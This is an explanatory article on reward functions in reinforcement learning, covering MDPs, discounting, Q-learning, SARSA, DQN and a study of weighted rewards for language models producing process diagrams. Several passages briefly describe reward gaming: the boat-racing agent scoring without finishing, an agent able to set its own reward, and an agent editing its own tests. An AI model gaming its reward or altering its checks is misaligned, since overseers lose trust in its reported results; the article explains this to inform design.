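# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: scalar and probabilistic feedback and how algorithms learn from it

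## Reinforcement learning in brief: actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a number, called the reward, that it receives after acting. A chess program may receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A language model in training may receive 1 when its answer to a mathematics question is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Nobody shows the program the correct move or answer, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring more reward.

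In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish reinforcement learning. An action can affect both the next reward and the situation, and through the situation, every later reward. They also warn that "reinforcement learning" refers to a kind of problem, the methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and that confusing the problem with the methods causes many misunderstandings. The reward is part of the problem, and a learning algorithm is a method that can run on whatever reward a designer supplies.

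### Origins

The idea behind reinforcement learning comes from the study of animals. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated a "law of effect": an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Delay weakens the effect. Thorndike thought that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button to get out of a box if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never form the habit if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

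Engineers later built machines on the same principle. In 1933 Thomas Ross described one that found its way through a simple maze and stored the route in the settings of switches, and in 1948 Alan Turing outlined a "pleasure-pain system" for a computer. Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, played noughts and crosses with matchboxes, one for each position. A bead drawn at random from the box determined the move, and after the game Michie added or removed beads according to the result. The mathematics of delayed consequences developed separately in control theory, where Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process in 1957. According to Sutton and Barto, Chris Watkins's 1989 work fully combined the two lines of research. The first edition of their textbook, published in 1998, gave the field much of its present vocabulary.

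### The loop and the Markov decision process

The learner and decision maker is the agent. Everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step t the agent observes a state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. The record of an attempt therefore looks like this:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for Aₜ has the index t+1 because it arrives with the next state. Some authors write Rₜ for the same quantity. A time step can be any stage at which the agent makes a decision, and need not be a fixed interval of time. The decision can be as small as setting a motor's voltage or as large as choosing a medical treatment.

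A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal model of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and a function

P(s′, r | s, a),

which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. For every pair of s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. The function covers the reward as well as the movement between states, so an MDP leaves room for rewards that vary at random.

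Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, a high and a low battery charge. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to recharge. If it searches on a low charge, then with probability β the charge stays low and the robot collects cans as usual. With probability 1 − β the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

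"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. This is a restriction on how the designer describes the situation more than on the world, because the state has to include everything about the past that still makes a difference. For example, a picture of a chessboard is not enough, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved. The state has to include that fact, and other rules of chess require further additions. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a more general case, in which the agent receives only observations and uses them to update an internal state. The MDP is the simpler case in which the observation reveals the environment's full state.

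The agent acts according to its policy, π, and learns by changing it. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt.

### Two running examples

The first example is a corridor of three cells with an exit at the end. The agent starts in cell 1. In each cell it can step forward or wait. Stepping forward from cell 3 reaches the exit, gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other action gives a reward of 0. The shortest route takes three moves, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

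In the second example a language model answers a question. The state is the question, the action is the whole answer, and the attempt ends after that one action. A correct answer receives 1 and any other answer receives 0. (One could also treat each word as an action and the text so far as the state. With a single reward at the end, the simpler reading is usually enough.) Let p be the success probability, the chance that the current policy produces a correct answer. It is the sum of π(a|s) over all the answers a that are correct. The average reward over many attempts is then

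p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The randomness in this example comes from the policy, since the model may give a different answer each time. The reward for any given answer is fixed.

### Returns and discounting

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the return makes "over time" precise. Where the interaction breaks into separate attempts, called episodes, the simplest return is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Some tasks have no end, however, such as the control of an industrial process, and there a plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less:

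Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

In the corridor γ is 0.9, and the return from the start of the shortest route is

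G₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

Working backwards is often easier, because each return equals the next reward plus the discounted return that follows it: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The return from cell 3 is 1, from cell 2 it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and from cell 1 it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The question example has only one reward, so the return equals that reward for any γ.

Discounting also changes what counts as good behaviour. If the agent in the corridor waits once before it sets off, the return falls from 0.81 to 0.729. With γ = 1, the return would be 1 however long the agent waited before leaving. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a maze-running robot receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and never gets better at escaping. Every run that ends in escape has the same return, however long it took. Discounting would give faster escapes higher returns, and so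 would a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze. The discount factor is therefore part of the task definition, and changing it can change the task even if every reward stays the same.

### Values

A return describes one attempt, after the fact. Before the attempt the agent can only have an expectation, and this is the value. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected return from that state if the agent follows π:

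V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], with actions chosen by π.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. If π is to always step forward, Q for stepping forward in cell 1 is 0.81 and Q for waiting there is 0.729.

Values depend on the policy, even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose that the agent tosses a coin in every cell and steps forward only on heads. In cell 3 it then has an even chance of a reward of 1 and an even chance of being in cell 3 again one step later, so

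V(3) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(3), which gives V(3) = 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91.

The same reasoning gives about 0.74 for cell 2 and 0.61 for cell 1.

| Cell | Reward for stepping forward | Value if the agent always steps forward | Value if the agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

In the question example the value of the question is simply p, and it rises as the policy improves.

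### Exploration

An agent that knew the value of every action under the best policy could always pick the one with the highest value. In practice it has only estimates, which it can improve only by acting. Each time it acts, it must choose between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means taking the action with the highest estimated value. Exploration means taking another action, probably for less immediate reward, to learn whether it is better than estimated.

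The simplest setting for the conflict between exploration and exploitation is the k-armed bandit, a problem with one state and k actions, named after a slot machine with k levers. Each lever pays a random amount around its own unknown average. A common rule is ε-greedy: with a small probability ε the agent picks any action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated average reward. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the favoured action has a probability of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and each of the others has 0.01. Sutton and Barto compared such rules on 2,000 randomly generated ten-armed problems and concluded that even simple ways of balancing exploration and exploitation work much better than exploitation alone. Most of the much more elaborate methods rely on assumptions that full reinforcement learning tasks violate or that nobody can check. A language model usually explores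 more simply, through random sampling of its answers.

### Labels, returns, values and losses

Several other quantities in machine learning resemble a reward, and it is easy to mistake them for one.

In supervised learning, a label is the correct answer. If a question has four options and C is correct, the label is C whichever option the model chose, whereas a reward of 0 for choosing B rules out only B and leaves three candidates. Sutton and Barto call labels instructive feedback, which doesn't depend on the action taken, and rewards evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on it. A reward alone also doesn't show whether something better was available. An agent that waits once in the corridor and then collects 0.729 has no sign that 0.81 was possible. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, while pure supervised learning does not. Labels carry more information, but someone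 has to produce them, and for many interactive tasks it is impractical to collect correct examples for every situation the agent will meet.

Reward and value can also differ, because reward is immediate and value includes the rewards expected later. Stepping forward from cell 1 earns no immediate reward, yet the cell has a value of 0.81 under the best policy. Sutton and Barto use the example of a grid in which the agent moves at random, loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge, and discounts future rewards at 0.9. One special square gives a reward of 10 but sends the agent to a spot beside the edge, where collisions are likely, so the special square's value is only 8.8. Another gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent to a safer spot, and this second special square has a value of 5.3, which is more than its reward. The environment provides the rewards, but the agent has to estimate the values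 from experience, which is much harder.

The optimiser is the part of the training program that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. In supervised learning the loss usually follows directly from the label; a common choice is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In reinforcement learning the algorithm has to construct a loss from the rewards, and different algorithms construct different losses from the same rewards. Suppose that an agent always steps forward in the corridor and estimates the value of cell 1 at 0.5. If it observes a return of 0.81, the squared-error loss is (0.81 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.096. Moving the estimate to 0.81 reduces the loss to zero, but the agent still walks the same way and collects the same reward. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent is doing better, so researchers usually plot the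 return to check.

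## What a reward function is and who computes it

A reward function determines the reward for a given state and action. It lies outside the learner, which often receives only the resulting numbers. In the textbook chapter *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem*, for example, the agent starts with a list of possible states and actions, but not the reward function or the dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another).

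### The forms of a reward function

Authors write reward functions in four common forms:

- R(s): the reward depends only on the state.
- R(s, a): it depends on the state and the action.
- R(s, a, s′): it also depends on the state that follows.
- p(r | s, a): each possible reward has a probability, given the state and the action.

R(s) needs a convention about when the agent receives the reward. In the corridor, the agent earns 1 for stepping forward from cell 3. Attaching the 1 to cell 3 would also reward the agent for waiting there, so the designer can attach it to the exit instead. The return from the start is still 0.81 if the agent receives the 1 on arrival, and 0.9³ = 0.729 if it receives the 1 a step later, for being at the exit. The best policy is the same in both cases, but anyone comparing returns across papers has to know which convention each paper uses.

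The distribution p(r | s, a) carries more information than R(s, a). It comes from the MDP's function P(s′, r | s, a) by adding up the probabilities over all next states, and its average is R(s, a):

R(s, a) = Σ r × p(r | s, a), summed over all rewards r.

A fixed reward is the special case in which one value of r has probability 1. (Rewards that depend on the earlier history fit none of the four forms unless the designer adds that history to the state.)

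### Averaging over the next state

R(s, a, s′) turns into R(s, a) when one weights each next state by its probability:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′), summed over all next states s′.

Take the can-collecting robot on a low battery. Suppose that it collects 2 cans on average when a search goes well, that this happens with probability β = 0.9, and that a flat battery costs it 3. Then

R(low, search) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5.

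This averaging doesn't change the value of any policy as long as the dynamics stay the same, because the expected next reward is 1.5 either way. The individual rewards are different, since no single search brings in 1.5. Sutton and Barto changed their notation between editions partly for this reason. The first edition gave only expected rewards, which are enough for dynamic programming (computing values from a known model) but not for reinforcement learning.

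The averaged form becomes inaccurate when the dynamics change. Suppose the battery ages and β falls to 0.5. The correct average is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, but a stored table of R(s, a) still contains 1.5. If waiting brings in 1 can on average, a robot that counts only the next reward (γ = 0) does better by searching only when β is above 0.8. It should now wait, but with the old table it would keep searching. A table of R(s, a, s′) would still be correct, because its entries, 2 and −3, don't depend on β. Only the transition probabilities would need updating.

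An agent that learns directly from the rewards it receives will detect the change, because it has to be rescued more often. The danger is greater for a method that stores R(s, a) and plans with it. Murphy describes model-based methods that learn the transition probabilities and R(s, a) separately, then compute a policy from them. If such a method updates only the transition probabilities after a change, its stored rewards are out of date. A designer who copies averaged rewards from a simulator to a real robot can make the same mistake.

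Even R(s, a, s′) can be an average. The 2 in the example is the expected number of cans, so it would be wrong in an office where people had stopped drinking from cans. The rule "1 for each can and −3 for each rescue" would still hold after that change too.

### Reward functions in use

A reward function can be as simple as a constant or as complex as a large evaluation program. The last row of the table comes from *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026), which trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams.

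| Task | Reward | What it depends on | What computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill | −1 per step until the car reaches the top | Nothing, while the episode lasts | The simulator |
| Go | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for every earlier move | The final position | A program that applies the scoring rules |
| Atari video games | Change in the game's score | The states before and after the action | The game and the training program |
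| DeepSeek-R1, a language model for reasoning | A reward for a correct answer plus one for the required format | The question and the response | A program that applies fixed rules |
| Writing code | Result of unit tests, for example the share that pass | The task and the code | A program that runs the tests |
| Process diagrams | Weighted sum of three quality scores, or a penalty if the output is invalid | The description, a reference diagram and the output | An evaluation program |

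Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 at every step, with no separate reward for reaching the hilltop. Reaching it matters only because that ends the episode and stops the −1s, so the rule for ending an episode can matter as much as the reward. In the Atari games, the designers based the reward on the score that already existed for human players. OpenAI did the same with a boat-racing game, as it describes in *Faulty reward functions*. It assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the agent found a way to score highly without finishing.

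The simplest way to view the three language-model tasks is to treat a whole output as one action, as in the question example. The designer of such a reward often has to combine several qualities into one number and choose how much each counts.

### One reward in six versions

Rombach and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. Their evaluation program first checks whether an output is a valid diagram with at least two elements. A valid diagram receives three scores between 0 and 1. The syntactic score averages 16 checks against the rules of the diagram notation, such as whether every branching point has a matching point where the branches rejoin. The pragmatic score averages 15 measures of complexity and is high for diagrams that are easy to read. The semantic score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram. The reward is

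R = w₁ × syntactic + w₂ × pragmatic + w₃ × semantic

for a valid output, with weights that add up to 1, and a fixed −1 or 0 for an invalid one. A diagram with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 earns 0.8 with equal weights, but 0.72 if the semantic score has a weight of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with an algorithm that compares four outputs for the same description, then tested them on 105 new descriptions. The table shows results for models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. The scores are in the order syntactic, pragmatic, semantic and are averaged over valid outputs only.

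| Weights | Reward for invalid output | Llama: scores | Llama: valid | Qwen: scores | Qwen: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.824, 0.794, 0.561 | 36 | 0.869, 0.807, 0.595 | 78 |
| Equal | −1 | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 102 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 | 101 |
| Equal, separate program code | −1 | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 | 101 | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 | 101 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.917, 0.931, 0.594 | 99 | 0.750, 0.964, 0.547 | 104 |
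| Syntactic 3/5 | −1 | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 82 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 | 99 |
| Pragmatic 3/5 | −1 | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 82 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 | 102 |
| Semantic 3/5 | −1 | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 38 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 | 92 |

With equal weights and the penalty, Llama produced 102 valid diagrams, up from 36, and all three of its scores rose. Giving one quality extra weight mostly did not improve it. Llama's syntactic score was lowest, at 0.662, when syntax had the most weight. For Qwen, extra weight on the pragmatic score raised it from 0.923 to 0.946, but the syntactic score fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

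Removing the penalty made no significant difference to Llama's scores, but Qwen began to produce nearly the same simple diagram structure for every description, with a syntactic score of about 0.750 each time. Qwen also produced slightly more valid outputs, so the penalty must have had an effect other than preventing invalid ones. Rombach and colleagues suggest that it had kept the outputs varied, because different descriptions need different valid diagrams. They explain the lack of effect on Llama by saying that supervised fine-tuning had already made invalid outputs rare, which is hard to reconcile with 36 valid outputs out of 105.

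In these failures, the weighted rewards still scored the better model higher, but training on them did not produce it. Under the syntax-heavy weights, the Llama model trained with equal weights averages 0.86, while the one trained with the syntax-heavy weights averages 0.68. The same is narrowly true of Qwen without the penalty. If invalid outputs count as 0, the model trained with the penalty averages 0.76 and the one trained without it averages 0.75. A reward function therefore has to be judged together with the algorithm and the starting model. Rombach and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that comparing the four outputs gives a noisy signal if they hardly differ on the quality with the most weight.

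Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but the evidence for this is limited. The two equal-weight versions with a penalty compute the same reward, yet Llama's syntactic scores under them differ by almost 0.06, so small gaps in the table may have nothing to do with the reward. The fall to 0.662 is much larger. But the ranking also depends on the starting point. When Llama was trained without supervised fine-tuning, the semantic-heavy version scored higher than equal weights on all three measures and produced 93 valid diagrams instead of 88.

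### Why the textbook puts reward outside the agent

In all these examples, a program separate from the policy computes the reward. Sutton and Barto make this separation a general rule. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles. They also count the reward computation as part of the environment, even if it happens inside the robot's or animal's body, because it defines the task.

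Suppose the agent in the corridor had one more action, which set its reward to any number it chose. The best policy would be to stay in cell 1 and choose the largest number available, and the agent would have no reason to look for the exit. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may still know a great deal about what lies beyond it, including how the reward works. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve.

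One objection to this rule is that it places reward in the environment, even though reward depends on what the designer wants. A maze contains walls and an exit, but no rewards. For the same maze, one designer may want a robot to escape quickly and another may want it to map every passage. Yet the function P(s′, r | s, a) treats both the maze and the designer's wishes as part of the environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more broadly that the field concentrates on modelling environments at the expense of agents.

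Murphy's survey describes the reward in both ways. In its opening diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal, while in its definition of the MDP, the environment sends the reward. Murphy also describes tasks in which the reward is 1 if the agent reaches a goal state g and 0 otherwise. The goal is a separate input in these tasks, so the same environment can be used with any number of goals. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes a neural network that turns signals from the user and the world into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The heart rate comes from the world, but someone has to decide that it counts toward the reward and by how much.

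The objection is right about the ordinary meaning of "environment", and there is also a practical reason to store the reward rule separately from the dynamics, as in the ageing battery example. But moving the reward function into the agent does not give the learner control over it. The agent would need an internal boundary between the part that computes rewards and the part that learns from them, and the learning part would still have to be unable to rewrite the rule. Sutton and Barto allow for this, since they place the boundary differently for different purposes, and a complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. "Outside the learner" is therefore more exact than "in the environment". When a company trains a language model, the policy and the answer checker may run on the same computer, but the checker is still outside the learner if neither the model's outputs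 nor the training updates can alter it. Real systems do not always guarantee this. For example, an agent with permission to edit its own tests can change its reward in a way the designer never intended.

### An entropy bonus, a curiosity bonus and a reward model

Three common quantities are harder to classify. The test is whether the state and the action determine the number by a rule that the learner cannot change.

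An entropy bonus fails the test. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) × ln π(a|s), summed over all actions a.

Some algorithms add a multiple of H, the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, to what the agent maximises, to stop it from settling on one action too early. H is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the agent that tosses a coin in each cell and 0 for the agent that always steps forward. Both agents may step forward from cell 1 to cell 2, but their bonuses differ, so the bonus can't be a function of state and action alone. The learner can also raise the bonus by changing its own probabilities. The bonus is therefore part of the learning algorithm's objective rather than the reward function, even when a programmer adds it to the reward in the code.

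A curiosity bonus gives the agent extra reward for exploring. In the version that Murphy describes, the bonus is large when the agent has seldom tried an action in a state. It could be 1/√N, where N is the number of tries including the present one, which gives 1 on the first try, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent keeps the count itself, but the part that chooses actions cannot set the count at will and can earn a large bonus only by trying something unfamiliar. If the state includes the counts, the bonus is an ordinary function of state and action, and for that part of the agent it is a reward. It is not part of the original task's reward function, though, so a fair comparison of two agents on that task should leave it out.

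A reward model serves as the reward function during policy training. Researchers fit the network to human judgements beforehand and usually keep its parameters fixed while the policy learns, so the same prompt and response always receive the same number. The people who made the judgements need not see any of the new responses. Even if the model poorly reflects what they wanted, it is still a reward function, because the definition requires only that it determine the reward. Reward functions can also be learned from other data. Murphy gives the example of MineCLIP, a network trained on videos and matching text, which judges from the last few frames of the game Minecraft whether an agent is achieving a goal such as shearing a sheep.

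If the researchers retrain the reward model partway through training, they give the policy a new reward function and, strictly, a new task. A language model that grades its own answers with the same parameters that training adjusts is a harder case, because an update can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient without changing the answers. The researchers can keep the reward function separate from the policy by grading with a frozen copy of the model.

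## Learning from reward by estimating values

The agent is rewarded only for the last move in the corridor, but it has to make the first two to reach the exit. The credit-assignment problem is working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. One family of algorithms approaches this problem by estimating values, which are the amounts of reward the agent can expect from each state and action. The agent learns these estimates and then prefers the actions with the highest ones.

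### The Bellman equation

Since a state's value is its expected return, taking the expectation of both sides of Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ gives

V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s].

Once the agent is in the next state s′, the earlier history no longer matters, so the expected return from there is V(s′). Averaging over the agent's possible actions, and over what may follow each of them, gives the Bellman equation:

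V(s) = Σ π(a|s) × P(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)], summed over all a, s′ and r.

The calculation that gave the coin-tossing agent a value of 0.91 in cell 3 was an example of this. Each state has one such equation, so a designer who knows P can solve them together.

For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over the agent's next actions. The optimal action values Q* satisfy

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)], summed over all s′ and r,

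where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Value iteration finds Q* by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess, over and over. If every entry in the old guess is within 1 of its true value, every entry in the new guess is within γ, because the rewards are the same and only the discounted future values differ. Mathematicians call a step that shrinks the largest error in this way a contraction. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce a largest error of 1 to at most about 0.005.

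### The temporal-difference error and Q-learning

Value iteration needs P, which the agent usually doesn't know. It can still compare what it expected with what happened one step later. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ).

V(Sₜ) is the old estimate. The first two terms form the target, a newer estimate that includes one reward the agent has received. A positive error means the step went better than expected. TD learning adds αδₜ to V(Sₜ), where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

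Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to the optimal action values:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)].

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the current estimate for the action just taken, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that followed, and the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, or 0 if the attempt has ended. Some algorithms use a softened maximum instead. The square brackets contain the TD error.

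Suppose that α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the corridor, all estimates start at 0, and the agent always steps forward. In the first attempt, the first two moves have a TD error of 0 because they bring no reward and lead to cells with estimates of 0. The last move has an error of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. In the second attempt, the middle move has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. The first move's estimate stays at 0 because it is updated before the middle move's estimate rises. It first changes in the third attempt, when its target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025.

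| After attempt | First move | Middle move | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Optimal value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

Information about the reward moves back one step per attempt. In a corridor of 100 cells, the estimate for the first move would stay at 0 for 99 attempts, and during those attempts the agent would have no reason to prefer stepping forward from cell 1.

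The TD errors divide the credit exactly among the steps. In the third attempt they are 0.2025, 0.45 and 0.25. Discounted to the start, they add up to 0.2025 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.81, which is the difference between the return and the starting state's estimated value of 0.

The agent could instead wait for the end of the attempt and move each estimate halfway towards the return that followed. This is a Monte Carlo method, and it is faster in the corridor, where the estimates reach 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after one attempt. But where outcomes vary, a full return varies more than a TD target because it includes the luck of every remaining step rather than just one. Sutton and Barto compared the methods on a random walk through five states, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the right-hand end. TD learning was consistently more accurate when averaged over 100 runs. At the time, nobody had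 proved that either method is faster in general. Intermediate methods use several real rewards before they bootstrap, and on Mountain Car, four steps worked best.

### When the estimates converge

Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 under two main conditions when it uses a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. First, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, which an ε-greedy policy can ensure if every state remains reachable. Second, the learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random outcomes fade to zero. A learning rate of 1/n on an entry's nth update meets both requirements on the sums.

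A constant learning rate of 0.5 still works in the corridor, because nothing there is random. But if the exit gave a reward of 1 half the time, at random, and 0 otherwise, the estimate for the last move would keep fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, however long training lasted.

Q-learning can be badly wrong before it converges, because it learns from the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate is 1 with probability 3/4, so it averages 0.5. In an example from Sutton and Barto, this bias at first leads Q-learning to strongly prefer an action worth −0.1 to one worth 0. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the best action and the other to evaluate it.

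### SARSA and exploratory mistakes

SARSA is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It differs from Q-learning in one term of its target, which is Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁), where Aₜ₊₁ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory. SARSA is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the values of the policy in use. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the values of the best policy while the agent follows another. If both learn from the agent that tosses a coin in every cell, with suitably decreasing learning rates, Q-learning's estimate for stepping forward from cell 1 approaches 0.81. SARSA's approaches 0.67 because it includes the delay from the agent's future waiting.

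Sutton and Barto show the consequence on a grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent can move in four directions, so with ε = 0.1 it randomly steps off the edge with probability 0.025, which lowers the expected reward of each step along the edge by about 2.5. Q-learning leaves this loss out of its values and learns the route along the edge, from which the agent sometimes falls. SARSA includes the loss, so it learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training.

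Both sets of values are valid. Q-learning's route is better if exploration stops after training, and SARSA's is better if accidental moves continue or if falls during training do real damage. If ε gradually falls to 0, both methods learn the shortest route.

### Why the guarantee fails with neural networks

A table of values is impractical when there are more states than a computer can store or an agent can visit. A neural network instead estimates values from shared parameters, so correcting one estimate changes others, including those used to compute the targets.

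In an example from Sutton and Barto, one parameter w sets the estimated values of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. If no reward ever follows, both true values are 0. But when w is 10, moving to the second state looks like an improvement from 10 to 20, so TD learning raises w, which raises the second estimate twice as much. Each update from this transition multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, w grows by 8% per update and reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

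This can happen only if the agent keeps updating the first state without updating the second. On-policy training would also include the steps out of the second state, which would eventually reduce w. Q-learning with a neural network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which Sutton and Barto together call the "deadly triad". Any two can be made stable, but all three together may diverge, even when the environment is completely known.

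Divergence is possible but not certain. In 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged when it chose actions with a policy close to the one it was learning about, such as an ε-greedy policy, but nobody had proved that it couldn't. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the theory as incomplete. It reports a variant that is provably stable with linear approximation, which is much simpler than a neural network.

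### DQN on Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) showed that combining Q-learning with a deep neural network could work. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested it on seven Atari games in 2013 and on 49 in 2015. The network received the last four screen frames and estimated a value for each joystick action. Training reduced the squared TD error, with every reward clipped to between −1 and 1.

Two additions made the learning more stable. A replay buffer stored past transitions, and each update used a random batch from it instead of nearly identical consecutive frames. A second copy of the network, the target network, computed the maximum in the target and stayed fixed between periodic updates. This slowed the feedback in the w example, where each correction immediately raised its own target.

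According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DQN exceeded human-level performance on 29 of the 49 games, though Mnih and colleagues set human level at only 75% of a professional tester's score. Games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the same network design and main settings for many games was more convincing than solving one specially designed task.

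Later versions of DQN improved individual parts of the algorithm. Murphy's survey covers multi-step DQN and Double DQN, which reduces the bias from taking the maximum over estimated values. It also covers Rainbow, which combines several such changes. Other versions estimate the whole distribution of returns. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that by 2020 an agent with a separate controller for learning across games had succeeded in 57 games.

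DQN's two additions, the replay buffer and the target network, are still in use. The experiments in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a buffer of a million transitions and updated the target network every 10,000 decisions. But PQN, a more recent form of deep Q-learning, works without either. The new method in *Short-to-Long* (2026) did better than a scaled-up PQN agent on 40 of 57 games, though the median gain was only 0.049 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1.

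### Average reward instead of discounting

In tasks that never end, such as managing a queue or a power grid, the designer may care about the long-run rate of reward. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by

r(π) = the limit of (1/h) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₕ] as h grows.

Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between a short job, which takes one step and gives a reward of 1, and a long job, which takes two steps and gives a reward of 3 at the end. Always choosing the long job gives a higher average reward, 1.5 per step against 1. With γ = 0.4, however, the discounted value at the moment of choice is 1.67 for always choosing the short job and 1.43 for always choosing the long one. The long job has the higher discounted value only when γ is above 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) notes that, more generally, optimal discounted values multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts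 them on a per-step scale, approach the optimal average reward as γ approaches 1.

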